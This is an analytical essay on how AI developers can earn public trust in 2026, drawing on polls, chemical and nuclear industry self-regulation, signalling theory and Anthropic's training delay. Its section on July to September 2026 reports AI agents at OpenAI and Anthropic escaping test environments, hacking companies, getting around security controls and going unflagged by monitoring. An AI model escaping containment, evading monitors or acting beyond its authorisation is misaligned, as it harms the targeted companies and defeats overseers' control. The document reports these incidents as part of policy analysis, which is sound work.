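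The widest gap between firms comes from the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America. Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. According to The Harris Poll, 18,523 people took part in February and March, and each rated only companies they said they knew, so Anthropic's rating excludes the roughly three quarters of Americans who have no opinion of it. Those who did rate Anthropic may have been thinking of its recent refusal to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Several of Slingshot's respondents praised that refusal.

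The public therefore judges AI developers as a group mostly because it knows little about each one, and a highly visible action can set one company apart. Professional buyers and regulators know more than the average respondent, but these polls do not show how those two groups judge the companies.

### The events of July to September 2026

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI then admitted that the agent was its own. The agent had escaped from a closed environment during a security test, according to Cameron (2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Gioino (2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. In August, OpenAI disclosed in a technical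 report that it had missed several earlier warning signs (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

Ten days after reporting OpenAI's admission, the press reported that Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. Anthropic acknowledged that the models had been running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

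Between those disclosures, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow the pace of its most advanced work. Within nine hours, rival leaders Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had backed it on social media (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The four men issued separate statements, not a joint one, though press reports called this an endorsement of a potential pause. Amodei described a full pause as the hardest of several possible agreements between governments. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were not settled.

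The proposal was closer to public opinion than its reception might suggest. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% of Americans wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, more than half of respondents thought slower development would be good, and nearly three in four said technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm (International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026)).

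Many critics still distrusted the companies behind the proposal. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their plan was another attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules written to suit itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everyone. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that outside auditors would remain "company-controlled" until the companies had settled and published their commitments.

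In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) adds that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while preparing to raise an expected $100 billion from investors. Sceptics also pointed to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, which had investigated the OpenAI incident.

### How much of the distrust was spillover?

A company suffers a spillover when outsiders trust it less because another company failed, even though they have learned nothing new about the company itself. This can be reasonable, because one firm's failure may be evidence about practices the whole industry shares.

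Suppose outsiders think the industry is equally likely to be strict (70% of its firms are careful) or lax (30% are careful). Each year, a careful firm has a 1% chance of a serious incident and a careless firm has a 10% chance. Before any incident, outsiders think any particular firm has a 50% chance of being careful.

| Estimated chance of being careful | Before any incident | After an incident at firm A | After a further incident at firm B |
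|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50% | 9% | 7% |
| Firm B | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Firm C, about which there is no news | 50% | 43% | 38% |

B and C each lose seven points after the incident at A, because it raises the chance that the industry is lax from 50% to 66%. B loses another 36 points after its own incident. The spillover in this example comes from uncertainty about what the firms have in common, so B and C would have lost nothing from A's incident if outsiders had already known for certain how many firms were careful.

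Anthropic was in B's position in 2026, but it disclosed its own incident too soon after OpenAI's disclosure for anyone to tell how much trust it had lost because of OpenAI's incident alone. Google would be a better test, because the accounts of the summer concern incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. But every poll above that names individual companies ended before July. The fall in global markets after Amodei's essay is not a measure of that loss either, since Olson attributes it to worries about what slower AI development would do to economic growth.

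Much of the criticism in September would have made sense without the Hugging Face incident. Sacks and Gomez objected that the leading companies stood to gain from rules that would protect their lead. That gives outsiders a reason to doubt all four companies, but the companies shared this interest before OpenAI's agents escaped. Other criticisms, such as those about OpenAI's missed warnings and Anthropic's plans to raise money, each concerned one company.

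The clearest example of someone generalising from a few firms to the rest came from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan told reporters in September, speaking of AI labs in general after recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Chan was partly judging a common practice, because companies often run their internal models with fewer safeguards. The case shows that people speak of AI developers as a group when one of them fails, but not how much trust an uninvolved developer loses.

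Older industries provide firmer evidence. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that the share prices of 47 other chemical companies fell too, though less for those that had previously disclosed more about their environmental affairs. Investors may have expected stricter regulation of the whole industry, whatever they thought of each firm's safety. Either way, the companies lost market value because of an accident at a competitor's plant.

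### The reputation commons

*Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (King, Lenox and Barnett, 2002) compares an industry's reputation to a common pasture. Each farmer gains by grazing one more cow, but all the farmers share the damage to the grass. Similarly, every firm benefits from its industry's good reputation, but a firm that cuts its safety spending keeps all the savings and bears only part of the harm to that reputation.

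The earlier example of four AI developers that look alike to buyers has this structure. A firm that spends $50 million on safeguards generates $100 million in sales for the group but receives only $25 million of that. If all four firms spend the money, each spends $50 million and receives $100 million. Yet any one of them could earn $25 million more by stopping, because it would save $50 million and lose only $25 million in sales.

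An industry body can remove the temptation to make such cuts if the average penalty per cut, counting those it never detects, exceeds $25 million. If the body detects half of all cuts, the penalty for each detected cut must exceed $50 million. If it detects one in ten, the penalty must exceed $250 million. A body that neither inspects nor punishes its members does not reduce the temptation.

Firms can also escape the problem by making their individual conduct visible, so that each has its own reputation to lose. King, Lenox and Barnett call this privatising the commons. It appeals mainly to better firms, while worse ones have reason to prefer a shared reputation.

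### Responsible Care: a better name without better members?

The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985 and that the US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted in 1988. Members had to commit to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling emergencies and running plants safely. During the programme's first decade, members assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but did not.

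King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members performed better than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public US register in which factories report their emissions, to follow thousands of facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

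A dirty company gained more than a clean one from a respectable label, and the label was easy to get because nobody checked whether members had earned it. The result was adverse selection, with dirtier companies more likely to join. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that this was avoidable. The forestry industry's programme, which did expel members, attracted companies that were cleaner than average.

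Responsible Care may still have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) studied how chemical companies' share prices reacted to accidents at other companies' plants. These accidents did more harm to other chemical firms after Bhopal than before it, but the harm diminished after the industry set up Responsible Care.

If both findings are right, investors became less inclined to blame the whole industry for one firm's accident, even though members' emissions did not justify the change. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The Toxics Release Inventory began publishing plant-level data at about the same time, which may have helped investors tell companies apart.

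Later evidence on performance is mixed. Two 2013 papers by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger each compare about 3,000 plants. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

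One possible explanation is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, a voluntary code works best where members already have their own reasons to follow it. AI developers would be more likely to follow a code on protecting their models from theft than one on preventing criminals from misusing them.

The chemical industry's trade association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, but the industry's reputation has not recovered, at least among consumers. Of the 198 brand categories in Laughlin's report, chemicals are the second most distrusted, behind tobacco, and AI is the tenth.

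### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The US nuclear industry built a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Its managers concluded that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. Later that year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which all operators of commercial reactors joined. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute is titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

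INPO inspects every plant about every two years. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know from experience what a badly run control room looks like. The teams watch people at work, interview them and give management a list of problems to correct. INPO then grades the plant.

The grades stay within the industry. According to Rees, INPO's president showed chief executives one another's grades at a private annual meeting, so the head of a poorly run utility had to face the people whose plants that utility endangered. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

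INPO criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure removed managers whom a regulator might have struggled to remove, but only after the regulator had shut the plant.

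INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, which suggests better management. But output measures reliability more directly than safety, and the regulator tightened its rules in the same period.

INPO also benefited from conditions that do not apply to AI. Most utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing a visiting engineer how their plant worked. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn valuable secrets. INPO may also raise average safety, and so justify more trust in the group, without helping the public tell which plants are the worst.

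### Punishment inside the group

INPO both tells people about past conduct and punishes it. A laboratory experiment in *Sustaining Group Reputation* separates the two. Participants belonged to groups and played a trust game with changing partners. One player could give money to another in the hope of getting more back, and the other was free to keep it. Players knew their partner's group but not their partner's identity, so nobody could build an individual reputation.

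Some participants learned how members of a group had behaved in earlier transactions. As in Tirole's model, the group's past then had lasting effects, with good behaviour increasing its gains from later exchanges and bad behaviour reducing them. Other participants could punish members of their own group, and the threat alone was enough to discourage bad behaviour.

For an industry, this suggests that sharing information can entrench a bad reputation as easily as a good one, and that allowing members to punish one another may do more to prevent misconduct. Punishment is harder to arrange outside a laboratory, because a trade association has to discover the misconduct and its members then have to agree to act against a company that pays membership fees and might later vote to punish them.

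### What an AI industry body would need

AI developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Hassabis went further in July 2026 and proposed a US-led body to test advanced models. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, and that their talks had begun before the September statements.

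| Body | Who belongs | Who checks the members | Strongest sanction | What outsiders learn about each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of the trade association | The members themselves | Expulsion, never used | Little |
| INPO | All US nuclear operators | Its staff and people from other plants | Pressure from peers, backed by an insurer and a regulator | Almost nothing |
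| FINRA | Nearly all brokerages that deal with the public, by law | Its own examiners | Expulsion, which ends the firm's business with the public | Its disciplinary record |
| Frontier Model Forum at its founding | Developers that met its conditions and chose to join | Nobody | None announced | That it is a member |

The Forum looks more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. Its founding announcement required members to develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work, but it set out no inspections or expulsion procedure. The Forum publishes technical guidance, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats. This work may well prevent accidents, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust one member more than another, and a careless member has the same association with Anthropic and Google as a careful one.

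FINRA is much stronger because it has legal backing. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong, so a bad firm cannot avoid scrutiny by staying out. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. Compulsory membership also gives expulsion its force. An AI developer expelled from a body with the same structure could keep selling its models unless the law, its insurers or its largest customers required membership.

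A voluntary body faces a difficult choice about whom to admit. If it admits everyone, it may attract members that want the label more than the discipline, as Responsible Care did. If it admits only a few, the founders can write standards that suit themselves and shut out competitors. Gomez raised that objection in September, when Amodei proposed that the US government exempt the leading developers from some antitrust rules so that they could coordinate. Open membership with demanding inspections would address both concerns better than restricted membership, but the inspectors would have to be independent of the founders.

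Expulsion is also harder in a small industry. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so losing one has little effect on it. A body with six members that expelled OpenAI or Google would lose much of its income and its claim to speak for the industry. The remaining members might prefer to overlook a violation, especially if they feared being expelled next. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a delay before the next release, would be easier to impose often and therefore more credible.

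Musk has suggested a form of peer inspection, in which American and Chinese developers would test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial motive to look for them. They also have a motive to exaggerate what they find, or to agree quietly to be lenient with each other. INPO's inspectors had less reason to exaggerate, since their own plants would suffer if the public came to fear nuclear power.

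Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that in addition to testing, outside evaluators need measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and rules requiring the company to fix what they find. In describing the talks, Rubio-Licht does not mention who could expel a member or whether the body would publish results for each company.

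Publication matters most to a buyer choosing between developers. Suppose, as before, that 40 of every 100 developers are trustworthy, and that an industry body admits all 100. If it never expels anyone, the buyer can only estimate a 40% chance that a given member is trustworthy. If its inspectors find 30 of the 60 untrustworthy members, and the body expels and names them, the estimate for each remaining member rises to 40/70, or 57%. If the body only warns those 30 in private, some may improve, but the buyer cannot know which members were warned.

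Secrecy probably also helps INPO's inspectors learn more, because plant staff do not expect their admissions to be published. FINRA keeps routine examinations confidential but publishes disciplinary actions against firms and individual brokers. An AI body could likewise keep its inspectors' notes private but name any developer that failed to fix a serious fault by a deadline.

Even a public record works only if people act on it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to study American financial advisers. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct in future. Roughly half lost their jobs after an offence, but other firms hired many of them. Some of those firms appeared to specialise in customers who were unlikely to check an adviser's record.

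## Promises and sacrifices a developer can make on its own

A careful developer can try to show outsiders that it is trustworthy without an industry body vouching for it. It can publish a promise, postpone a model or give up some control over its business. Whether outsiders should treat these actions as evidence of trustworthiness depends on what a less trustworthy developer would lose by taking them.

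### Why the difference in cost matters

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a university degree could raise a worker's pay even if it taught them nothing useful. If able people find studying easier than others do, a degree may be worth the effort only for them, and employers can then use it to recognise them.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Let V be what a developer gains when outsiders believe it is trustworthy, for example through extra sales or cheaper capital. A signal costs a trustworthy firm c_T and any other firm c_O. It can separate the two only if

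$$c_T \le V < c_O$$

Suppose that V is $10 million:

| Cost to a trustworthy firm | Cost to any other firm | Who gains by sending the signal | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $6 million | Both | Nothing (pooling) |
| $4 million | $12 million | Only the trustworthy firm | Which firm is trustworthy (separation) |
| $9 million | $9 million | Both | Nothing |
| $12 million | $12 million | Neither | Nothing |

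An expensive signal does not show that a firm is trustworthy if untrustworthy firms also profit from sending it. If a signal brings in $10 million and costs every firm $9 million, an untrustworthy firm still makes $1 million by sending it. But a signal that costs a trustworthy firm only $4 million identifies that firm if copying it would cost the others $12 million.

In practice, outsiders would probably pay less for a signal that many untrustworthy firms send. Suppose 40 of every 100 developers are trustworthy, and outsiders pay $10 million multiplied by their estimate of the probability that the sender is trustworthy. If copying the signal costs $6 million, no more untrustworthy firms will copy it once that estimate falls to 60%, which happens when about 27 of the 60 send it. The signal's likelihood ratio is then 2.25, so it may still be useful to a buyer even though it doesn't separate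 firms completely.

### Why words alone reveal little

Economists call a message cheap talk when it requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Crawford and Sobel found in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that listeners can still learn from cheap talk if their interests are close enough to the speaker's.

Suppose only the developer knows how safe its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and it wants buyers to believe the model is 0.1 safer than it is. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the developer can then credibly tell buyers whether the model is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. Buyers who hear "below" estimate 0.15, and those who hear "above" estimate 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly 0.3 would like them to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those estimates, so it is indifferent between the two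 messages. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, buyers would learn nothing from what it said.

A developer that wants to seem as trustworthy as possible, whatever the truth, has no such limit on how far it would exaggerate. Its claim to take safety seriously is therefore uninformative unless the developer has something to lose by making it.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Beneficence signalling includes anything developers do that indicates their technology and methods are good for society, even if they didn't mean it as a message. Rosenstock argues that a declaration of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such declarations are also the ones that behave well, and if this remains true under commercial pressure.

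A company can send an easy signal without changing what it does, while a signal that requires large sacrifices may leave it unable to compete. Signals can also lose their meaning without anyone setting out to deceive. If companies with impressive ethics statements attract more customers, other companies will copy the statements, and outsiders can then doubt what any one statement means.

### What a rival would lose by copying

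An untrustworthy firm can copy a promise by keeping it or by pretending to keep it, and will choose whichever is cheaper. If keeping the promise costs K, exposure costs L, and q is the chance of exposure, then

$$c_O = \min(K,\ qL)$$

Let K be $15 million and L $30 million. If outsiders discover one broken promise in five, pretending costs an untrustworthy firm $6 million on average, and it can profitably copy the signal. If they discover two in five, pretending costs $12 million and copying is no longer profitable. A trustworthy firm keeps its promises anyway, so better detection does not raise its costs.

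The same question can be asked of the main signals a developer can send:

| Signal | What an untrustworthy rival would lose by copying it |
|---|---|
| Published safety policy | The staff time to write it, unless someone enforces it |
| Voluntary pledge | Very little, unless someone checks |
| Delayed training or release | Sales and perhaps its position in the race, for as long as the delay lasts |
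| A board that shareholders do not control | Some control, if the board is independent and can use its powers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Some of the secrecy that lets it cut corners |
| Support for binding law | Nothing if the bill fails, and the freedom to cut corners if it passes |
| Acceptance of liability | Expected damages, which are higher for a careless firm |

### How policies and pledges have held up

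Policies and pledges are the easiest of these signals to copy, and companies have also found them easy to abandon. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. The review was very probably the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which came out the same week and reached a matching conclusion.

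*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven independent experts graded companies in six areas for the index. The index described four leading developers weakening their commitments to pause, and companies reversing their bans on military work. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a school in Iran. The grades depend on the experts' opinions, but anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing old and new versions of the policies.

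Companies could rewrite their promises instead of secretly breaking them. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), on a website critical of the industry, points out that each company sets its own danger thresholds, runs its own tests and judges its own compliance. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. Such a clause may be sensible, but it also means that the promise requires the least sacrifice when competition makes it hardest to keep.

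A developer can also stop publicizing its pledges to governments. Anthropic removed from its website several commitments it had made with the Biden administration in 2023, according to a watchdog group cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The removal does not show that Anthropic abandoned the practices, and by July 2026 the company was again explaining in the same part of its site how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. But outsiders had no way to enforce the pledges, whether or not they were posted.

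### One policy through its revisions

Anthropic was among the first companies to promise to stop under stated conditions. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic says it published in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy, saying it needed a more flexible approach. The new text allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate protection. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

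The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* describes the replacement as a nonbinding framework that Anthropic expects to change. The company promised to disclose more about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

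Kaplan's reason is plausible. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the world may be no safer and the careful developer has less influence. But an untrustworthy developer could give the same reason, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic is trustworthy. The withdrawal does show that outsiders should have put less weight on the original promise, because Anthropic could abandon it before keeping it required much sacrifice.

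One abandoned promise is also weak evidence about whether a developer will keep its others. When Anthropic gave up one commitment in the February revision, it was taking some risk to defend another, its limits on military use, against threats from the US Department of Defense.

### Boards, whistleblowers, laws and liability

A developer can try to make its promises more credible by giving someone else the power to enforce them. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company that sells OpenAI's products, and in principle it can put safety before profit. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general for adding a director who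 is not on the company's board.

An untrustworthy company could easily copy this structure by appointing sympathetic directors. Even independent directors may be unable to use their formal powers. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. To judge a developer's trustworthiness by its board, outsiders would need to know who can remove the directors and whether the board could survive a conflict with employees and investors.

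Protecting whistleblowers makes misconduct more likely to be exposed. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 40% could distinguish trustworthy firms from untrustworthy ones, because an untrustworthy firm would have more to hide and so more to lose. But a company might break a promise not to retaliate. The contracts employees sign matter more, as OpenAI's history suggests. It used to make departing employees agree not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, and dropped the practice after journalists exposed it in 2024.

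A developer's support for binding law can be evidence that it is trustworthy if the support makes the law more likely to pass, since rules that require care burden careless firms more. A developer risks little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass or would require little. Some companies may also support regulation because it would burden smaller competitors. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER bill in Congress, while Anthropic's Amodei has called for a law that would let the government block both training and release. Both positions may be sincere, but because both companies are asking for regulation, the request alone does little to distinguish them.

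Liability is more promising because it costs a careless firm more than a careful one. The careful developer described earlier has a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and the careless one has a 1% risk. If each promises to pay $4 billion after a catastrophe, the promise costs the careful firm an average of $4 million a year and the careless firm $40 million. With V at $10 million, only the careful firm gains by making the promise. But if the careless firm would go bankrupt after paying $900 million, its expected cost falls to $9 million a year, so it gains by making the promise too.

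Developers have not promised to pay for every catastrophe regardless of fault. Amodei argues that AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies already have this liability, so keeping it would cost them much less than a promise to pay regardless of fault. Because it is legally enforced, it would also bind untrustworthy firms.

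### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a more substantial sacrifice. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. The essay that announced it, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the laws it proposes. They include:

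- **The delay.** Pretraining moved from November to January to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.
- **A pause in releases.** Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It also limited its own staff's use of one model during further testing.
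- **A waiting period.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.
- **A transfer of staff.** Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders.

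Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it more informative than the industry's earlier pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously stopped some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after a model got around its security controls. Any company has reasons to stop after a public failure, if only to calm its customers, and those reasons are weaker when no failure has occurred.

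How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. In a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the pause and gave a median estimate that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

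The waiting period could matter more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not modelled |
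| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day waiting period (60–90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

Both columns rely on the same group's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure what the public gains rather than what Anthropic loses. A company could lose important contracts through a six-week delay that barely slows the arrival of dangerous AI. Still, if Anthropic's researchers can make up most of the lost time, the delay probably shortens its lead by less than six weeks.

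### Would an untrustworthy developer have done the same?

Delaying a release makes the model safer, which a trustworthy developer values and an untrustworthy one does not. Suppose that each week of delay costs any developer $1 million in lost business, and that a trustworthy developer values the extra safety at $500,000 a week. With V still at $10 million, a six-week delay costs the trustworthy developer a net $3 million and the untrustworthy one $6 million, so both gain by announcing it. A 12-week delay costs them $6 million and $12 million, so only the trustworthy developer gains. In this example, a delay separates the two if it lasts more than 10 weeks and no more than 20.

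Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figures, but the example shows why a genuine sacrifice can be too small to identify a trustworthy firm. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that pretraining has stopped, or that it would otherwise have started in November. An untrustworthy rival short of chips could present an unavoidable delay as a safety measure. Moving more than 100 employees is harder to fake because they would know, though the company could later move them back.

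Another difficulty is that a company in the lead loses less by waiting. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related point about Amodei's September essay, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If a delay is easier mainly for the leading developer, outsiders may learn who is ahead instead of who is trustworthy, just as employers would learn about wealth instead of ability if a degree were cheaper mainly for rich students. Under Anthropic's revised policy, being ahead is one of the conditions for a delay.

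Investors' reaction also added to the suspicion that such moves serve the business. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Parekh notes that they had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. The rise does not prove that investors were rewarding the delay, since the essay contained other news and the shares may have been recovering anyway.

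The delay could have been sincere even if investors rewarded it. In Spence's model, a trustworthy firm makes a $6 million profit from its signal when the signal costs $4 million and V is $10 million. Requiring a company to lose money to prove its sincerity would rule out every signal that works. But if shareholders pay more for a company that delays, an untrustworthy developer has a stronger reason to announce a delay too, so the signal has to cost the untrustworthy developer more to remain informative.

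Amodei (2026) is open about the commercial motive. The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an attempt to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety. Recruitment is one way this is meant to work. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

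If this strategy succeeds and every company adopts a practice, the practice will no longer distinguish Anthropic. That would be good if the others really follow the practice, but bad if they copy only its appearance. Mowshowitz raises a milder version of the problem, in which job candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, giving other companies a false idea of its importance.

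Different audiences also drew different conclusions from Anthropic's conduct, as one would expect from Rosenstock's analysis. Days before the company's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. After the November announcement, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Lifland welcomed the essay but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. These critics are mainly asking whether the measures make AI safe enough, and a developer could show that it is sincere without meeting that standard.

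A developer acting alone may be unable to do much more. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competitive pressure discourages each company from slowing down alone. Past some point, a delay costs even a trustworthy firm more than V. The firm then has to choose between its principles and its business, because it can't expect to recover the loss through its reputation.

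### Making good conduct easier to prove

Before the 2024 US election, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that better evidence could make smaller sacrifices informative. His *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* defines benignness as posing no significant danger to third parties. To judge a developer benign, outsiders would need high confidence that it will not cause or enable a catastrophe, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that they would see any harmful change of plan early enough to respond.

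Brundage argues that this would help developers as well as the public. A company that can see its rivals taking precautions has less reason to cut corners to keep up. In Spence's terms, being careful costs a company less when its rivals are careful too. Without such evidence, each company may assume that its rivals are cutting corners and race to keep up with them.

The most convincing evidence is often secret. To prove that it had stopped pretraining, a developer might have to reveal how it uses its computing clusters, which could help competitors or thieves. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm particular claims without publishing the evidence, and that companies could exchange information in stages as trust grows. Rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on those the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud, would make false claims riskier.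 The rewards would need careful design, because large ones could also tempt people to invent misconduct or leak dangerous technology.

Brundage would start with public trials on commercial AI systems. The precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Some developers may still refuse, because a convincing signal can require a company to give up its freedom to change its plans.

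## What companies disclose and how public scorecards rank them

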